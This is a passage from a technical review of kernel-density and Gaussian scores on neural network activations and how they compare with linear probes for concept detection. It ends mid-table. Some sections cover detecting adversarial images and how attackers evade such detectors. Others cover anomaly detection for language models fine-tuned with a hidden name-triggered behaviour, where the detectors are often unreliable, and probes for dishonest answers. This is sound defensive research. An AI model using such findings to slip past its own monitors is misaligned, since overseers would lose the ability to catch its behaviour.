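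Adding a tiny constant to each density before taking logarithms would also prevent errors, but it would hide the problem. With a constant of $10^{-9}$, the X-ray's ratio would become 1, the same as for an image halfway between striped and plain.

### Error rates in place of densities

*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* describes FLUENT, a system that explains an image's class with rules written by experts, such as one defining a bumble bee as having a fuzzy body and no dense hair on its hind legs. A trained linear classifier predicts whether each concept is present. The paper applies Bayes' rule to the classifier's error rates instead of to densities, so the likelihood ratio for a prediction of "present" is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate.

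We can do the same with the eight examples. A detector that reports stripes for ratios above 1 gets all four striped photographs right and one of the four plain ones wrong, so its ratio for "present" is 1/0.25 = 4. The jacket, the zebra crossing and the X-ray all get this ratio, whereas the densities gave them 1.29, about 3,400 and $6 \times 10^{14}$ respectively. Counting errors protects against extreme extrapolation and needs only two rates per concept, however many dimensions the layer has, but it discards the difference between borderline and clear cases.

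Small counts can still produce extreme values. The detector missed none of the four striped photographs, so the estimated probability of "absent" for a striped photograph is zero. FLUENT replaces such zeros with $10^{-12}$, which would make a single "absent" almost conclusive evidence against stripes. Adding one imaginary example to each count would give a more sensible ratio of 1/4.

To score a rule, FLUENT considers every combination of true concept values that satisfies it. For each combination, it multiplies the error rates of the predictions by how common the concepts are, then adds up the results. It multiplies this sum by the probability that the network would predict the class it did if the rule's class were correct, and divides the product by the total of these products over all rules. Each rule's score uses only the concepts the rule mentions, so different rules are scored on different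 evidence and the result is not a true posterior probability. The scoring also favours short rules, because each mentioned concept would halve the score even if the predictions were pure guesses.

On photographs of bees, the selected rule matched the expected one for 44% to 98% of images, depending on which of 12 networks supplied the features. One network had an average confidence of 0.967, but its rules were right only 85.8% of the time. These figures may be optimistic because FLUENT also used all 600 test images to estimate the error rates of the class predictions.

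FLUENT also assumes that every image fits one of its rules, so it cannot abstain. With a density over the activations, it could reject unfamiliar images before scoring the rules.

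## What tests of density scores on hidden activations have found

No published study appears to have tested the method directly by fitting kernel densities to activations from inputs with and without a human-labelled concept, then reporting how often the likelihood ratio was right. Studies with suitable data use classifiers instead. For example, *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) collects images for each candidate concept, records the activations of one layer, and measures how well classifiers with flat and curved boundaries detect the concept on separate test images. *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* does something similar with logistic regression at every layer. Replacing each classifier with a pair of densities would test the method directly.

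The available evidence comes from related tasks, most of which involve detecting inputs that are unusual for a network. Researchers fit a density to the activations of ordinary inputs and flag new inputs whose density is low. The results are relevant to the abstention rule, under which a concept detector gives no answer when both likelihoods are very low. They are much less relevant to detecting a particular concept, such as stripes, because a low density does not show why an input is unusual. A zebra photograph, for example, could have a low density because it is blurred, shows the animal from above or is an X-ray. Two of the scores described below compare two densities, so they are closer to a test of the likelihood ratio.

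### Kernel densities and manipulated images

Feinman and colleagues used KDE on hidden activations in 2017 to detect adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. They used the last hidden layer because they assumed it contains the most helpful information. If a network mistakes an altered image of a cat for a dog, the image's activation should have a low density among the activations of real dog images. Carlini and Wagner showed later that year that an attacker who knows about such a detector can produce images that evade it. This matters less for concept detection, where usually nobody is trying to fool the detector.

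Kim and colleagues extended the idea into a score for software testing called likelihood-based surprise adequacy. It uses the kernel densities described earlier, one for each predicted class, with bandwidths from Scott's rule and a default variance threshold of $10^{-5}$ for discarding neurons. The surprise of a new input $x$, with activation $a(x)$ and predicted class $\hat y$, is

$$\text{surprise}(x) = -\log \hat p\,(a(x) \mid \hat y).$$

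A high score means that the activation is rare among training inputs in the same predicted class. The score resembles the concept likelihood $L_1$, except that it groups inputs by the network's predictions instead of by human labels. It has no counterpart to the background likelihood $L_0$.

Kim and colleagues tested the score on two small image classifiers, one for handwritten digits (MNIST) and one for ten kinds of object in colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Both networks were less accurate on ordinary test images with higher surprise scores. For a network that predicts steering angles, synthetic road images with higher surprise scores also tended to be harder for people to recognise.

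They then produced 10,000 adversarial images with each of five attacks. For each attack, they trained a logistic regression on the surprise values of 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 adversarial images and tested it on the remaining 9,000 of each. On the digits, the AUROC was at least 0.94 for every attack at each of the three earlier layers they tested. At the last hidden layer, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.94. An AUROC below 0.5 means the adversarial images tended to have lower surprise values than the ordinary ones.

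The results for CIFAR-10 were more mixed. The table gives the AUROC of the density score at its worst and best layers. The last column shows Kim and colleagues' distance score, the ratio of nearest-neighbour distances described earlier.

| Attack | What it does | KDE, worst layer | KDE, best layer | Distance, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Changes every pixel in one step | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
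| BIM-A | Takes small steps until the first error | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| BIM-B | Takes small steps and continues past the first error | 0.63 | 0.998 | 0.90 |
| JSMA | Changes a few chosen pixels | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| C&W | Searches for a very small change | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

No single layer was best for every attack. The last pooling layer gave KDE its best result on BIM-B and its worst on BIM-A and C&W. A likely reason is that BIM-B pushes an image far into the wrong class, where its activation becomes extreme, while BIM-A stops just across the boundary, where the activation still looks ordinary. Low density therefore detects some kinds of error much better than others. Kim and colleagues found no clear evidence that the density score works better in deeper layers, although the distance score did on CIFAR-10.

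The best-layer figures overstate how well both scores perform, because the best layer was chosen using the same test images. Someone looking for unforeseen anomalies has no examples to help them choose a layer in advance. Choosing a layer is easier for a concept like stripes, because the analyst can use some labelled photographs to choose it and others to test the choice.

### The 2021 review

Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, trained one digit classifier 100 times from different random starting points. They tested whether the density and distance scores could separate ordinary digits from adversarial ones and from digits with realistic corruptions, such as altered contrast. The density score had an average AUROC of 0.92 on adversarial digits and 0.78 on corrupted ones. The distance score did better on both, with 0.97 and 0.84.

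These averages can overstate how useful a detector is when it has to abstain. If the scores of ordinary and corrupted digits follow Gaussians with equal spread, a limit that rejects 5% of ordinary digits catches only about 29% of corrupted ones at an AUROC of 0.78, and about 41% at 0.84. A limit on the likelihood may well reject an X-ray, but it would probably let through many photographs with less obvious problems.

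Results also varied between training runs with the same architecture and data. The density score's AUROC on adversarial digits ranged from 0.88 to 0.96, with a standard deviation of 0.014, compared with 0.008 for the distance score. This variation doesn't matter when explaining one particular network, but anyone who claims that a type of network represents stripes should repeat the analysis on several separately trained copies.

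The bandwidth affected both the average AUROC and its variation between runs. Scott's and Silverman's rules gave good results with little variation, which mildly supports starting with them. Weiss and colleagues also found that the density score lost little accuracy when they fitted it to a random half of the training data. This is less reassuring for concepts with far fewer labelled examples, because half of MNIST's training data is still 30,000 digits.

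### The 2022 replication

Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, ranked test inputs so that a person with limited time could examine the likely misclassifications first. Their measure of a ranking is close to 100% if all the misclassified inputs come first and the network makes few errors, and about 50% if the order is random. They used 100 separately trained networks for most of their comparisons. The datasets were digits, pictures of clothes, the CIFAR-10 objects and film reviews, and for each they tested both the ordinary inputs and a larger set that included corrupted ones.

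They avoided adversarial images because an attack typically makes the smallest change that produces an error. This tends to leave the network's output undecided between classes, which gives an unfair advantage to scores that use only the output.

In the table, "Gaussian" means a separate Gaussian for each predicted class, and "output confidence" means ranking inputs by the network's highest class probability.

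| Test inputs | KDE | Gaussian mixture | Gaussian | Distance | Output confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.5% | 89.6% | 89.9% | 92.5% | 98.2% |
| Digits, with corrupted ones | 65.1% | 69.2% | 68.6% | 69.7% | 88.1% |
| Clothes | 61.0% | 64.1% | 64.3% | 76.7% | 86.4% |
| Clothes, with corrupted ones | 64.3% | 63.1% | 64.3% | 71.5% | 72.3% |
| Objects | 49.8% | 52.7% | 56.1% | 61.2% | 70.8% |
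| Objects, with corrupted ones | 47.3% | 50.7% | 53.0% | 57.9% | 68.8% |
| Film reviews | 55.8% | 56.0% | 65.8% | 66.2% | 73.5% |
| Film reviews, with corrupted ones | 56.1% | 57.6% | 64.1% | 65.2% | 68.9% |

KDE did no better than random ordering on the objects. The distance score and the Gaussian both beat it on all eight test sets, though the Gaussian led by only 0.03 percentage points on the clothes with corrupted images. Output confidence, the simplest score, did best on every test set.

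Output confidence can't be used to detect stripes in a network with no "striped" class, because the network has no output probability for them. Its success is also weak evidence about how well densities measure familiarity, since a network can classify an unfamiliar image correctly and misclassify a typical image that lies between two classes. The comparison between scores that use hidden activations is more relevant. In a layer with many neurons, a kernel density estimate (KDE) mostly reflects the distance to the nearest example, so its flexible shape could add little.

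Kim and colleagues had also used surprise to choose images for retraining. When Weiss and Tonella tried this, choosing inputs by the density score improved accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points over choosing them at random, and on the ordinary CIFAR-10 images it did slightly worse than random.

### Running time and numerical failures

For the digits, Weiss and Tonella needed 152 seconds to rank a test set with KDE, 60 seconds with the Gaussian and 1,060 seconds with the distance score. Output confidence took less than two seconds. These times depend heavily on the layer, hardware and software. Weiss and colleagues had scored 10,000 digits with KDE in 4 to 12 seconds, not counting the time to fit it. Parallel processing cut the time for the distance score from more than two minutes to 4 seconds on one computer.

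Speed is a minor concern when detecting concepts, because an analyst with 200 photographs of stripes compares each new input with 200 activations rather than the 60,000 from the full digit training set.

Kim and colleagues could not compute the density score on all neurons at once because of a loss of precision. Weiss and Tonella explain that with many neurons, rounding errors in the covariance matrix can crash the standard software. They kept only the neurons with the highest variance and added a small number to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, which prevented most crashes. In the rare cases that still failed, their program returned a surprise of 0.

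An analyst who fits a density to all 512 neurons from 200 photographs will run into this problem unless they first reduce the number of dimensions. When a fit fails, the program should report the error rather than return a default surprise of 0. A surprise of 0 corresponds to a likelihood of exactly 1, so a failed fit for the plain photographs would set $L_0$ to 1 for every input and make the likelihood ratio meaningless.

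### Mahalanobis distance

The Gaussian scores in these comparisons use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation lies from a group's mean in units of the group's own spread:

$$D_c(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1}(z-\mu_c)}.$$

Kimin Lee and three co-authors popularised the use of Mahalanobis distance on hidden activations in 2018. They fitted a Gaussian to each class's activations, with one covariance matrix for all classes, and scored an input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. Within one class, a larger distance always means a lower Gaussian likelihood, so the two give the same ranking.

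Later tests support this density score as a replacement for KDE, but not as a reliable detector. In the 2022 replication, it was faster than KDE and at least as accurate on every test set. On the film reviews, it almost matched the distance score and took 3 seconds instead of 43. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested it on detecting adversarial images. It reached an AUROC of about 0.8 on an ordinary image classifier, depending on the layer, but did no better than chance on a classifier designed to resist adversarial images.

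To detect stripes, the analyst needs the distance to both groups. For two Gaussians, the log likelihood ratio is

$$\log\frac{L_1}{L_0} = \frac{D_0^2 - D_1^2}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{|\Sigma_0|}{|\Sigma_1|}.$$

If the two determinants are equal, a deckchair with $D_1^2 = 9$ and $D_0^2 = 13$ gets a ratio of $e^2$, or about 7.4. An X-ray with $D_1^2 = 400$ and $D_0^2 = 404$ gets the same ratio. The published tests measure how well a large distance identifies inputs like the X-ray, not whether the difference between two distances identifies stripes.

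### Nearest neighbours and the 2025 comparison

Papernot and McDaniel proposed deep k-nearest neighbours in 2018. At each layer, the method finds the training inputs whose activations are closest to the new input's and counts how many have the label that the network predicts. If many have a different label, this suggests that the training data does not support the prediction. Unlike surprise adequacy, the method uses the neighbours' labels as well as their distances.

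A more recent score called DATIS, by Li and colleagues, also combines neighbours' labels with distances. Among the $k$ nearest training inputs, it calculates the support for each class $c$ as

$$p_c = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} \exp\left(-\lVert z-z_i\rVert^2/\tau\right)}{\sum_{i} \exp\left(-\lVert z-z_i\rVert^2/\tau\right)},$$

where $y_i$ is the label of neighbour $i$ and $\tau$ controls how quickly its influence falls with distance. The score is the support for the strongest other class divided by the support for the predicted class.

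This is almost the same calculation as the likelihood method. If $\tau = 2h^2$, each exponential is a Gaussian bump of width $h$, and the sum for class $c$ is proportional to the number of examples $n_c$ times the kernel density $L_c$. With $m$ for the predicted class and $o$ for the other one, the score is

$$\frac{p_o}{p_m} = \frac{n_o}{n_m}\cdot\frac{L_o}{L_m},$$

apart from the distant examples that the method leaves out. It is a likelihood ratio multiplied by prior odds, for two classes instead of a concept and its absence. Tests of DATIS are therefore among the closest available evidence on ratios of kernel densities.

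In *MetaSel*, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2025) tested density scores on image classifiers trained on ordinary images and then fine-tuned on corrupted ones. The task was to find as many misclassified images as possible while examining only a small part of the test set. They compared ten existing methods, including KDE, Mahalanobis distance and the distance score, with their own method, also called MetaSel. It trains an extra network on the outputs of both the original and the fine-tuned classifier.

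For corruptions of medium severity, there were 92 combinations of classifier and budget, with budgets between 1% and 10% of the test set. MetaSel came first in 89 and tied for first in the other three. The best existing method was as follows:

| Best existing method | Number of combinations |
|---|---|
| Meta-model, which trains several extra copies of the classifier | 43 |
| DATIS | 27 |
| NNS, which averages the network's outputs over neighbouring inputs | 15 |
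| Output confidence and similar scores, or TestRank (a learned ranking) | 7 |
| KDE, Mahalanobis distance or the distance score | 0 |

Computing time was no longer the main objection to KDE. It ranked the digits in 5.4 seconds, while the distance score took 165 seconds. For a much larger network with 100 classes, KDE took 63 seconds, compared with 48 seconds for Mahalanobis distance and 91 seconds for DATIS.

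DATIS ranked first 27 times, which suggests that comparing densities between labelled groups is more informative than measuring rarity within one group. The result is encouraging for the likelihood ratio, although the comparison was not designed to test it. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues computed the three surprise scores at the deepest layer, where KDE had done badly on most attacks in the earlier CIFAR-10 experiments. DATIS was also inconsistent, and overall it did about as well as scores that use the network's output. It had thousands of labelled examples, and its groups were classes that the network had learned to separate. The network was not trained to separate striped deckchairs from plain ones, so those two groups may overlap much more.

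### Anomalies in language models

Some tests on language models measure how well a detector can identify a hidden mode of behaviour, which is closer to a concept than general unfamiliarity is. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), by researchers at EleutherAI, uses models fine-tuned to answer correctly if a question mentions Alice and to follow an unreliable rule if it mentions Bob. The detector learns only from easy questions that mention Alice, then has to distinguish hard questions that mention Bob from hard questions that mention Alice.

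The original detector used probes that predict the model's answer from the activations at each layer. It joined the probes' outputs into one vector per question, fitted a Gaussian to the vectors from Alice's easy questions, and scored new questions by Mahalanobis distance. Its average AUROC was 0.95.

However, a detector could do well on this task by recognising the name "Alice". EleutherAI therefore repeated the experiment with 16 names of each kind, using different ones for fitting and testing, and performance fell on several datasets. The researchers then applied several scores directly to the activations of Mistral 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. EleutherAI reported some of the results in a research update, and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) added others. The first three scores in the table use only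 Alice's easy questions. The other three also use the activations of the test questions, without labels showing which are Bob's.

| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.871 |
| Local outlier factor, which compares how crowded neighbourhoods are | 0.846 |
| Mahalanobis distance on the top principal components only | 0.796 |
| Likelihood ratio of two Gaussians | 0.828 |
| Gaussian mixture with two components | 0.778 |
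| Quantum entropy | 0.936 |

The third row is relevant to the preprocessing for stripes, because keeping only the top principal components lowered the average AUROC from 0.871 to 0.796. The smaller components therefore seem to have contained useful information. On one dataset, about the populations of cities, however, the first principal component of a middle layer clearly separated normal from unusual behaviour. PCA can therefore work well for one property and badly for another in the same network.

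The likelihood ratio in the fourth row compares a Gaussian fitted to Alice's easy questions with one fitted to all the test questions. If a share $\pi$ of the test questions are Bob's, and $r$ is the true likelihood ratio of Bob's activations to Alice's, then exact densities would give

$$\frac{p_{\text{test}}(a)}{p_{\text{Alice}}(a)} = 1 - \pi + \pi r,$$

provided that Alice's easy and hard questions had the same distribution. This increases with $r$, so it would put the questions in the best possible order. In practice the ratio did worse than the Mahalanobis distance, which used less data, although the two averages may not cover exactly the same datasets. The loss must come from poor density estimates or from differences between easy and hard questions. One Gaussian is a poor description of test data that contains two kinds of behaviour. There were also fewer examples than dimensions,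 so Johnston and colleagues had to discard every direction in which the easy questions did not vary, and Bob's activations may have differed in some of those directions.

Quantum entropy, the most accurate score, handles the second kind of behaviour by rescaling the test activations so that Alice's easy questions vary equally in every direction, then looking for the direction in which the test questions vary most. The score combines the distance along that direction with the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. It works well if the unusual questions all differ from the normal ones in the same way, as they plausibly do when Bob always follows one rule. An analyst looking for stripes has labelled positives, so does not have to infer such a direction from unlabelled data.

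Results varied widely between datasets. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of at least 0.988 on all but three difficult datasets, which covered science questions, sentiment, and whether one sentence follows from another. The science questions were also unevenly split, with "true" the correct answer for more than 99% of the easy ones and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones, so even Alice's hard questions looked unlike the examples the detector had learned from. The same could happen with a detector for stripes if all the positive examples were clear close-ups and the new photographs showed faint stripes in the distance.

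Results were worse on another language model, Llama 3.1 8B. Quantum entropy averaged 0.791, and Johnston and colleagues report average scores below 0.8 on every non-arithmetic dataset, with many close to chance. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* calls the results discouraging because the detectors did not reliably catch the model's clearly unusual behavior.

The update also describes a more flexible density model, a normalising flow, which is a neural network that computes a density for each activation by transforming activations into a simple known distribution. It only matched the Mahalanobis distance. The researchers had trained the flow on activations from Llama before the fine-tuning, so the result suggests that a better density estimate will not help much if it describes the wrong set of inputs. It does not show whether a flexible density fitted to labelled examples would do better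 than a Gaussian.

The scores also tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Results from the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97. Johnston and colleagues found that performance closely followed how well a flat boundary could separate normal from unusual activations. If the same is true of concepts, density scores will do best where a linear classifier already works well.

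## How the method compares with linear probes

A linear probe looks directly for a flat boundary between the two groups. If likelihood scoring works best where such a boundary already exists, a probe may do just as well, and likelihood scoring would need some other advantage to be worth using.

### The logistic-regression probe

The most common linear probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and converts the total into a probability:

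$$P(c=1 \mid a) = \sigma(w^{\top}a + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The linear probe's boundary, where the probability is one half, is the flat surface $w^{\top}a + b = 0$. The weight vector $w$ is perpendicular to this surface, so analysts can also use $w$ as a concept activation vector.

Training chooses the weights that minimise a loss over $N$ labelled examples. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses a typical one:

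$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr] + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a striped photograph and 0 for a plain one, and $p_i$ is the probe's probability of stripes. The first part, the cross-entropy, punishes confident errors. A plain photograph adds 0.9 to the sum if the probe gives it a 60% probability of stripes, and 4.6 if the probability is 99%. The second part penalises large weights, and the analyst tunes its strength $\alpha$ on held-out data.

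The penalty is essential when there are more dimensions than examples. With 400 photographs and 512 numbers per activation, some plane will separate almost any labelling, including a random one, so without a penalty the weights would grow for as long as training continued. For the same reason, perfect accuracy on the training photographs isn't evidence that the activations encode the concept. Control labels, covered later, test for this problem.

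The probe's log odds are $w^{\top}a + b$. Like the two densities, they estimate the log likelihood ratio plus the log prior odds, but the probe never computes $L_1$ or $L_0$. The prior is the share of positives in the training set. With 200 photographs of each kind, the log prior odds are zero, so the probe's output is a log likelihood ratio. With 5 striped and 1,750 plain photographs, the log prior odds are −5.9, and the analyst has to subtract them from the output to get the log likelihood ratio. Many analysts instead weight the examples so that both groups count equally in the loss.

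### Two Gaussians can produce the same boundary

Suppose that both groups have Gaussian distributions with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Each log density contains the term $-\tfrac12 a^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}a$, which cancels in the ratio and leaves

$$\log\frac{L_1}{L_0} = (\mu_1-\mu_0)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}a - \tfrac12\left(\mu_1^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_1 - \mu_0^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_0\right).$$

This is a linear probe with weights $w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0)$. Calculating these weights from the estimated means and covariance is called linear discriminant analysis (LDA). *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning* (2026) notes that when the Gaussian assumption holds, LDA and a linear classifier trained on cross-entropy converge to the same answer as the amount of data grows.

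The inverse covariance matters because noise can be correlated across neurons. Suppose two neurons both respond to brightness, so that within each group they have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Stripes raise the mean of neuron A by 1 and leave neuron B unchanged. The formula gives A a weight of 2.78 and B a weight of −2.22. B alone can't detect stripes, but subtracting it removes much of the variation that brightness causes in A. The AUROC rises from 0.76 with A alone to 0.88 with both neurons. If the method instead multiplied separate densities for each neuron, it would ignore B and the AUROC would stay at 0.76.

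If the covariances differ, the squared terms no longer cancel. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, give the result for the general case:

$$\log\frac{L_1}{L_0} = -\tfrac12\, a^{\top}\left(\Sigma_1^{-1}-\Sigma_0^{-1}\right)a + \left(\Sigma_1^{-1}\mu_1-\Sigma_0^{-1}\mu_0\right)^{\top}a + \text{constant}.$$

When the variances differ between the two classes, the boundary is curved, and the likelihood ratio can help distinguish the classes even if their means are equal. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes activations with a Gaussian model in which a feature may differ between two classes in its mean, its variance or both. For example, suppose a neuron has a mean of 0 in both classes, but a variance of 4 for striped photographs and 1 for plain ones. The log ratio is then $0.375a^2 - 0.69$, which favours stripes whenever the neuron's output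 $a$ is more than 1.36 from zero in either direction, a pattern that a linear probe would miss.

### The bandwidth moves KDE between two simple rules

Kernel densities have no fixed boundary shape, but with a shared bandwidth they approach a familiar rule at each extreme. If $h$ is large compared with the distances between points, each bump is almost flat and $e^{-x}$ is close to $1-x$. The ratio becomes

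$$\log\frac{L_1}{L_0} \approx \frac{(\mu_1-\mu_0)^{\top}z}{h^2} + \frac{q_0-q_1}{2h^2},$$

where $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the average squared lengths of the vectors in the two groups. This is a linear score whose weights are the difference between the group means. It differs from a trained probe because, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out, the difference of means depends only on the two centres, while logistic regression fits its direction to all the training activations.

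With a bandwidth of 3, the exact ratio for the corduroy jacket in the one-dimensional example is 1.021, and the approximation gives 1.022. If the analyst has whitened both groups together, as in the specification for "striped", the method with a very wide bandwidth ranks photographs in the same order as LDA on the same components.

If $h$ is very small, only the nearest example in each group matters. With $r_1$ and $r_0$ as the distances to the nearest striped and plain examples, and equally large groups,

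$$\log\frac{L_1}{L_0} \approx \frac{r_0^2-r_1^2}{2h^2}.$$

The detector now reports the label of the nearest example, with far too much confidence. The jacket's value of 1.8 is halfway between its nearest striped and plain neighbours. At a bandwidth of 0.01, changing that value to 1.81 would raise the ratio from 1 to about $2 \times 10^{17}$.

With the bandwidth of 0.68 that Scott's rule gives for ten whitened components, the method behaves more like a nearest-neighbour classifier than a linear probe. An example 3.4 units away contributes about 4,600 times as much as one 4.4 units away, which is a typical distance in that space. Only a few neighbours therefore determine each score, which makes it noisier than a probe's. If cross-validation repeatedly selects a larger bandwidth, a linear rule may suit the data better.

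### Where a flat boundary fails

A linear probe fails when the positives form clusters on opposite sides of the negatives. Suppose that striped fabrics lie around −3 on some component, striped animals around 3, and plain photographs in between, each cluster with a variance of 1:

```
 fabrics            plain            animals
  ● ● ●             ○ ○ ○             ● ● ●
────┼─────────────────┼─────────────────┼────
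   −3                 0                 3
```

If fabrics and animals are equally common, both groups have a mean of 0. Logistic regression then gives the component a weight of about zero and every photograph a probability of about one half. Even the best single cut-off, at 1.73, classifies only 70% of photographs correctly, because it misses all the fabrics. The true likelihood ratio is $e^{-4.5}\cosh(3a)$, which exceeds 1 when $a$ is above 1.73 or below −1.73. Classifying by this ratio gives an accuracy of 91%. With enough photographs and a suitable bandwidth, KDE would find both regions even if nobody knew there were two clusters.

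This arrangement is less likely in a large layer than the drawing suggests, because it requires that no direction clearly separate the plain cluster from both striped clusters. If a direction separates the plain photographs from both striped clusters by 4 units, a linear probe can use it to reach 98% accuracy. A layer with more dimensions is more likely to contain such a direction.

A probe can also learn a curved boundary without estimating densities. In the drawing, a logistic regression that also receives $a^2$ would work well. Zhu and Khalili train such quadratic probes. A full matrix of squares and products for 4,096-dimensional activations would have about 17 million entries, so they build it from a few pairs of directions. On a test of telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, the quadratic probes did worse than a linear probe about as often as they did better. The linear probe was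 92.9% accurate, and the quadratic probes ranged from 88.9% to 94.7%, depending on the number of pairs.

### How much data each approach needs

A linear probe on all 512 numbers has 513 parameters. LDA needs 1,024 for the two means and 131,328 for the shared covariance matrix. The estimate of that matrix can be unstable even with more examples than dimensions. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), which uses LDA to distinguish human-written text from text by language models, shrinks the covariance estimate for this reason. Zhu and Khalili also use shrinkage and observe that, at its strongest, it reduces LDA to the difference of means. An analyst who fits Gaussians to a large layer with little data therefore ends up close to one of the simplest linear rules.

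A method with fewer parameters does not always need fewer examples. In *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Ng and Jordan (2001) found that logistic regression has the lower error when training data are unlimited, but that a generative classifier may approach its own, higher limit with far fewer examples. The generative classifier can therefore be more accurate on small datasets.

Their result concerns logistic regression and naive Bayes, the approach described earlier that multiplies a separate density for each neuron. The relevant versions of naive Bayes assume a simple shape for each density, which makes the boundary flat like the probe's. According to lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the two methods produce the same classifier in the limit of unlimited training data if the features are independent within each group. If they are not, logistic regression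 can compensate. For the neuron with 19 exact copies, it would split a single weight across all 20.

The number of examples needed to estimate the parameters well grows with the logarithm of the number of features for naive Bayes, and in proportion to the number of features for logistic regression. The logarithm of 512 is about 6, so the difference could be large for a whole layer of 512 features, although the constants also matter. It would be much smaller for ten principal components. Neither growth rate applies to KDE on several components at once, because KDE does not fit a fixed set of parameters. The finding therefore supports using simple Gaussians on small datasets, but not generative methods in general.

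#### Probes from a handful of positives

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes with very few positives to recognise spam from the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9b, and dishonest answers from those of Llama-3.3-70B. They compared balanced training sets with sets that added all the available negatives, 1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty. The table shows the average gain in AUROC from the extra negatives for the five probes that did best with 1 to 10 positives.

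| Task | 1–10 positives | 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | +0.045 | 0.000 |
| Honesty | +0.055 | +0.007 |

Extra negatives helped when positives were scarce and made almost no difference otherwise. The benefit did not clearly carry over to new kinds of input. When the researchers tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, extra negatives changed AUROC by +0.012 with few positives and −0.011 with more. The share of spam detected at a 1% false-alarm rate fell in both cases.

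They also used another language model to write additional spam. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Increasing the number 10- or 20-fold made the results worse, probably because the probes began to fit the style of the artificial emails.

These conditions were favourable because spam is an easy concept for a large language model, and Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only examples that the model answered correctly. Other concepts need more data. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) reduced training sets from 590 examples to 80. Probes for harmful and high-stakes text lost a few hundredths of AUROC, but probes for instructions lost up to 0.21 on one model.

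Tyagi and Heimersheim did not test LDA or any density model. Five positives are far too few to estimate a kernel density, but LDA could make good use of such an unbalanced dataset, because the shared covariance matrix can be estimated from the negatives and the positives are then needed only to estimate their mean. In ten whitened dimensions, the mean of five examples would still typically be off by up to 1.4 units, so the groups would have to be well separated.

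### Linear and richer detectors in language models

The largest of these comparisons, *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), covers 500 concepts. The researchers had a language model write texts containing each concept and used 144 training examples per concept, half of them positive. The test texts included difficult negatives that use a related word in another sense. The researchers took activations from two layers in each of two Gemma models and averaged the AUROC over concepts and layers.

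| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 |
| Logistic probe | 0.940 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both detection and steering | 0.938 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 |
| Best single feature of a sparse autoencoder, chosen with labels | 0.917 |
| Word counts, without activations | 0.914 |
| First principal component of the positives | 0.652 |

The three best methods did not differ significantly. KDE with very wide kernels reduces to the difference of means, as do two Gaussians with the same spherical covariance, so even the crudest density models matched a trained probe. The first principal component did poorly, which confirms that the direction of greatest variation need not be the one that distinguishes the concept.

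However, word counts came within 0.03 of the best method, so many of these concepts must have been easy to recognise from vocabulary alone. Such concepts don't test whether a curved boundary would help. Every method did worse when concepts were rare. When Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative texts, so that about 1% of texts were positive, the F1 score fell from 0.90–0.93 to 0.71–0.79 for the difference of means and from about 0.91 to 0.68–0.73 for the probe.

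#### A kernel method over several layers

The best evidence for curved detectors comes from Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*. Their detector, a recursive feature machine, predicts the label with a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples:

$$f(z) = \sum_{i} \alpha_i \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sqrt{(z-z_i)^{\top}M(z-z_i)}\right),$$

where $L$ is the bandwidth. The difference between two kernel densities, $L_1 - L_0$ in the notation used so far, has the same form, except that each striped example has the fixed weight $1/n_1$ and each plain one $-1/n_0$. The machine instead fits the weights $\alpha_i$ to the labels. It then calculates how sensitive $f$ is to each direction at the training examples and stores the result in the matrix $M$, which starts as the identity. In the next round, distances along influential directions count for more. This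 addresses a weakness of ordinary KDE, in which directions unrelated to stripes count as much as the relevant ones.

After several rounds, the researchers project each layer's activation onto the most influential directions, join the projections from all layers, and train a final predictor on them. The table shows accuracy on four tests with Llama-3.1-8B. The first three concern hallucinations (false or unsupported statements by a language model). One of these, HaluEval-Wild, involves sorting queries that tend to cause hallucinations into six categories. "Kernel" means the recursive feature machine, and the last three columns use the same method at each layer and for the final predictor.

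| Test | Kernel, best layer | Linear regression, best layer | Logistic regression, best layer | Kernel, all layers | Linear regression, all layers | Logistic regression, all layers |
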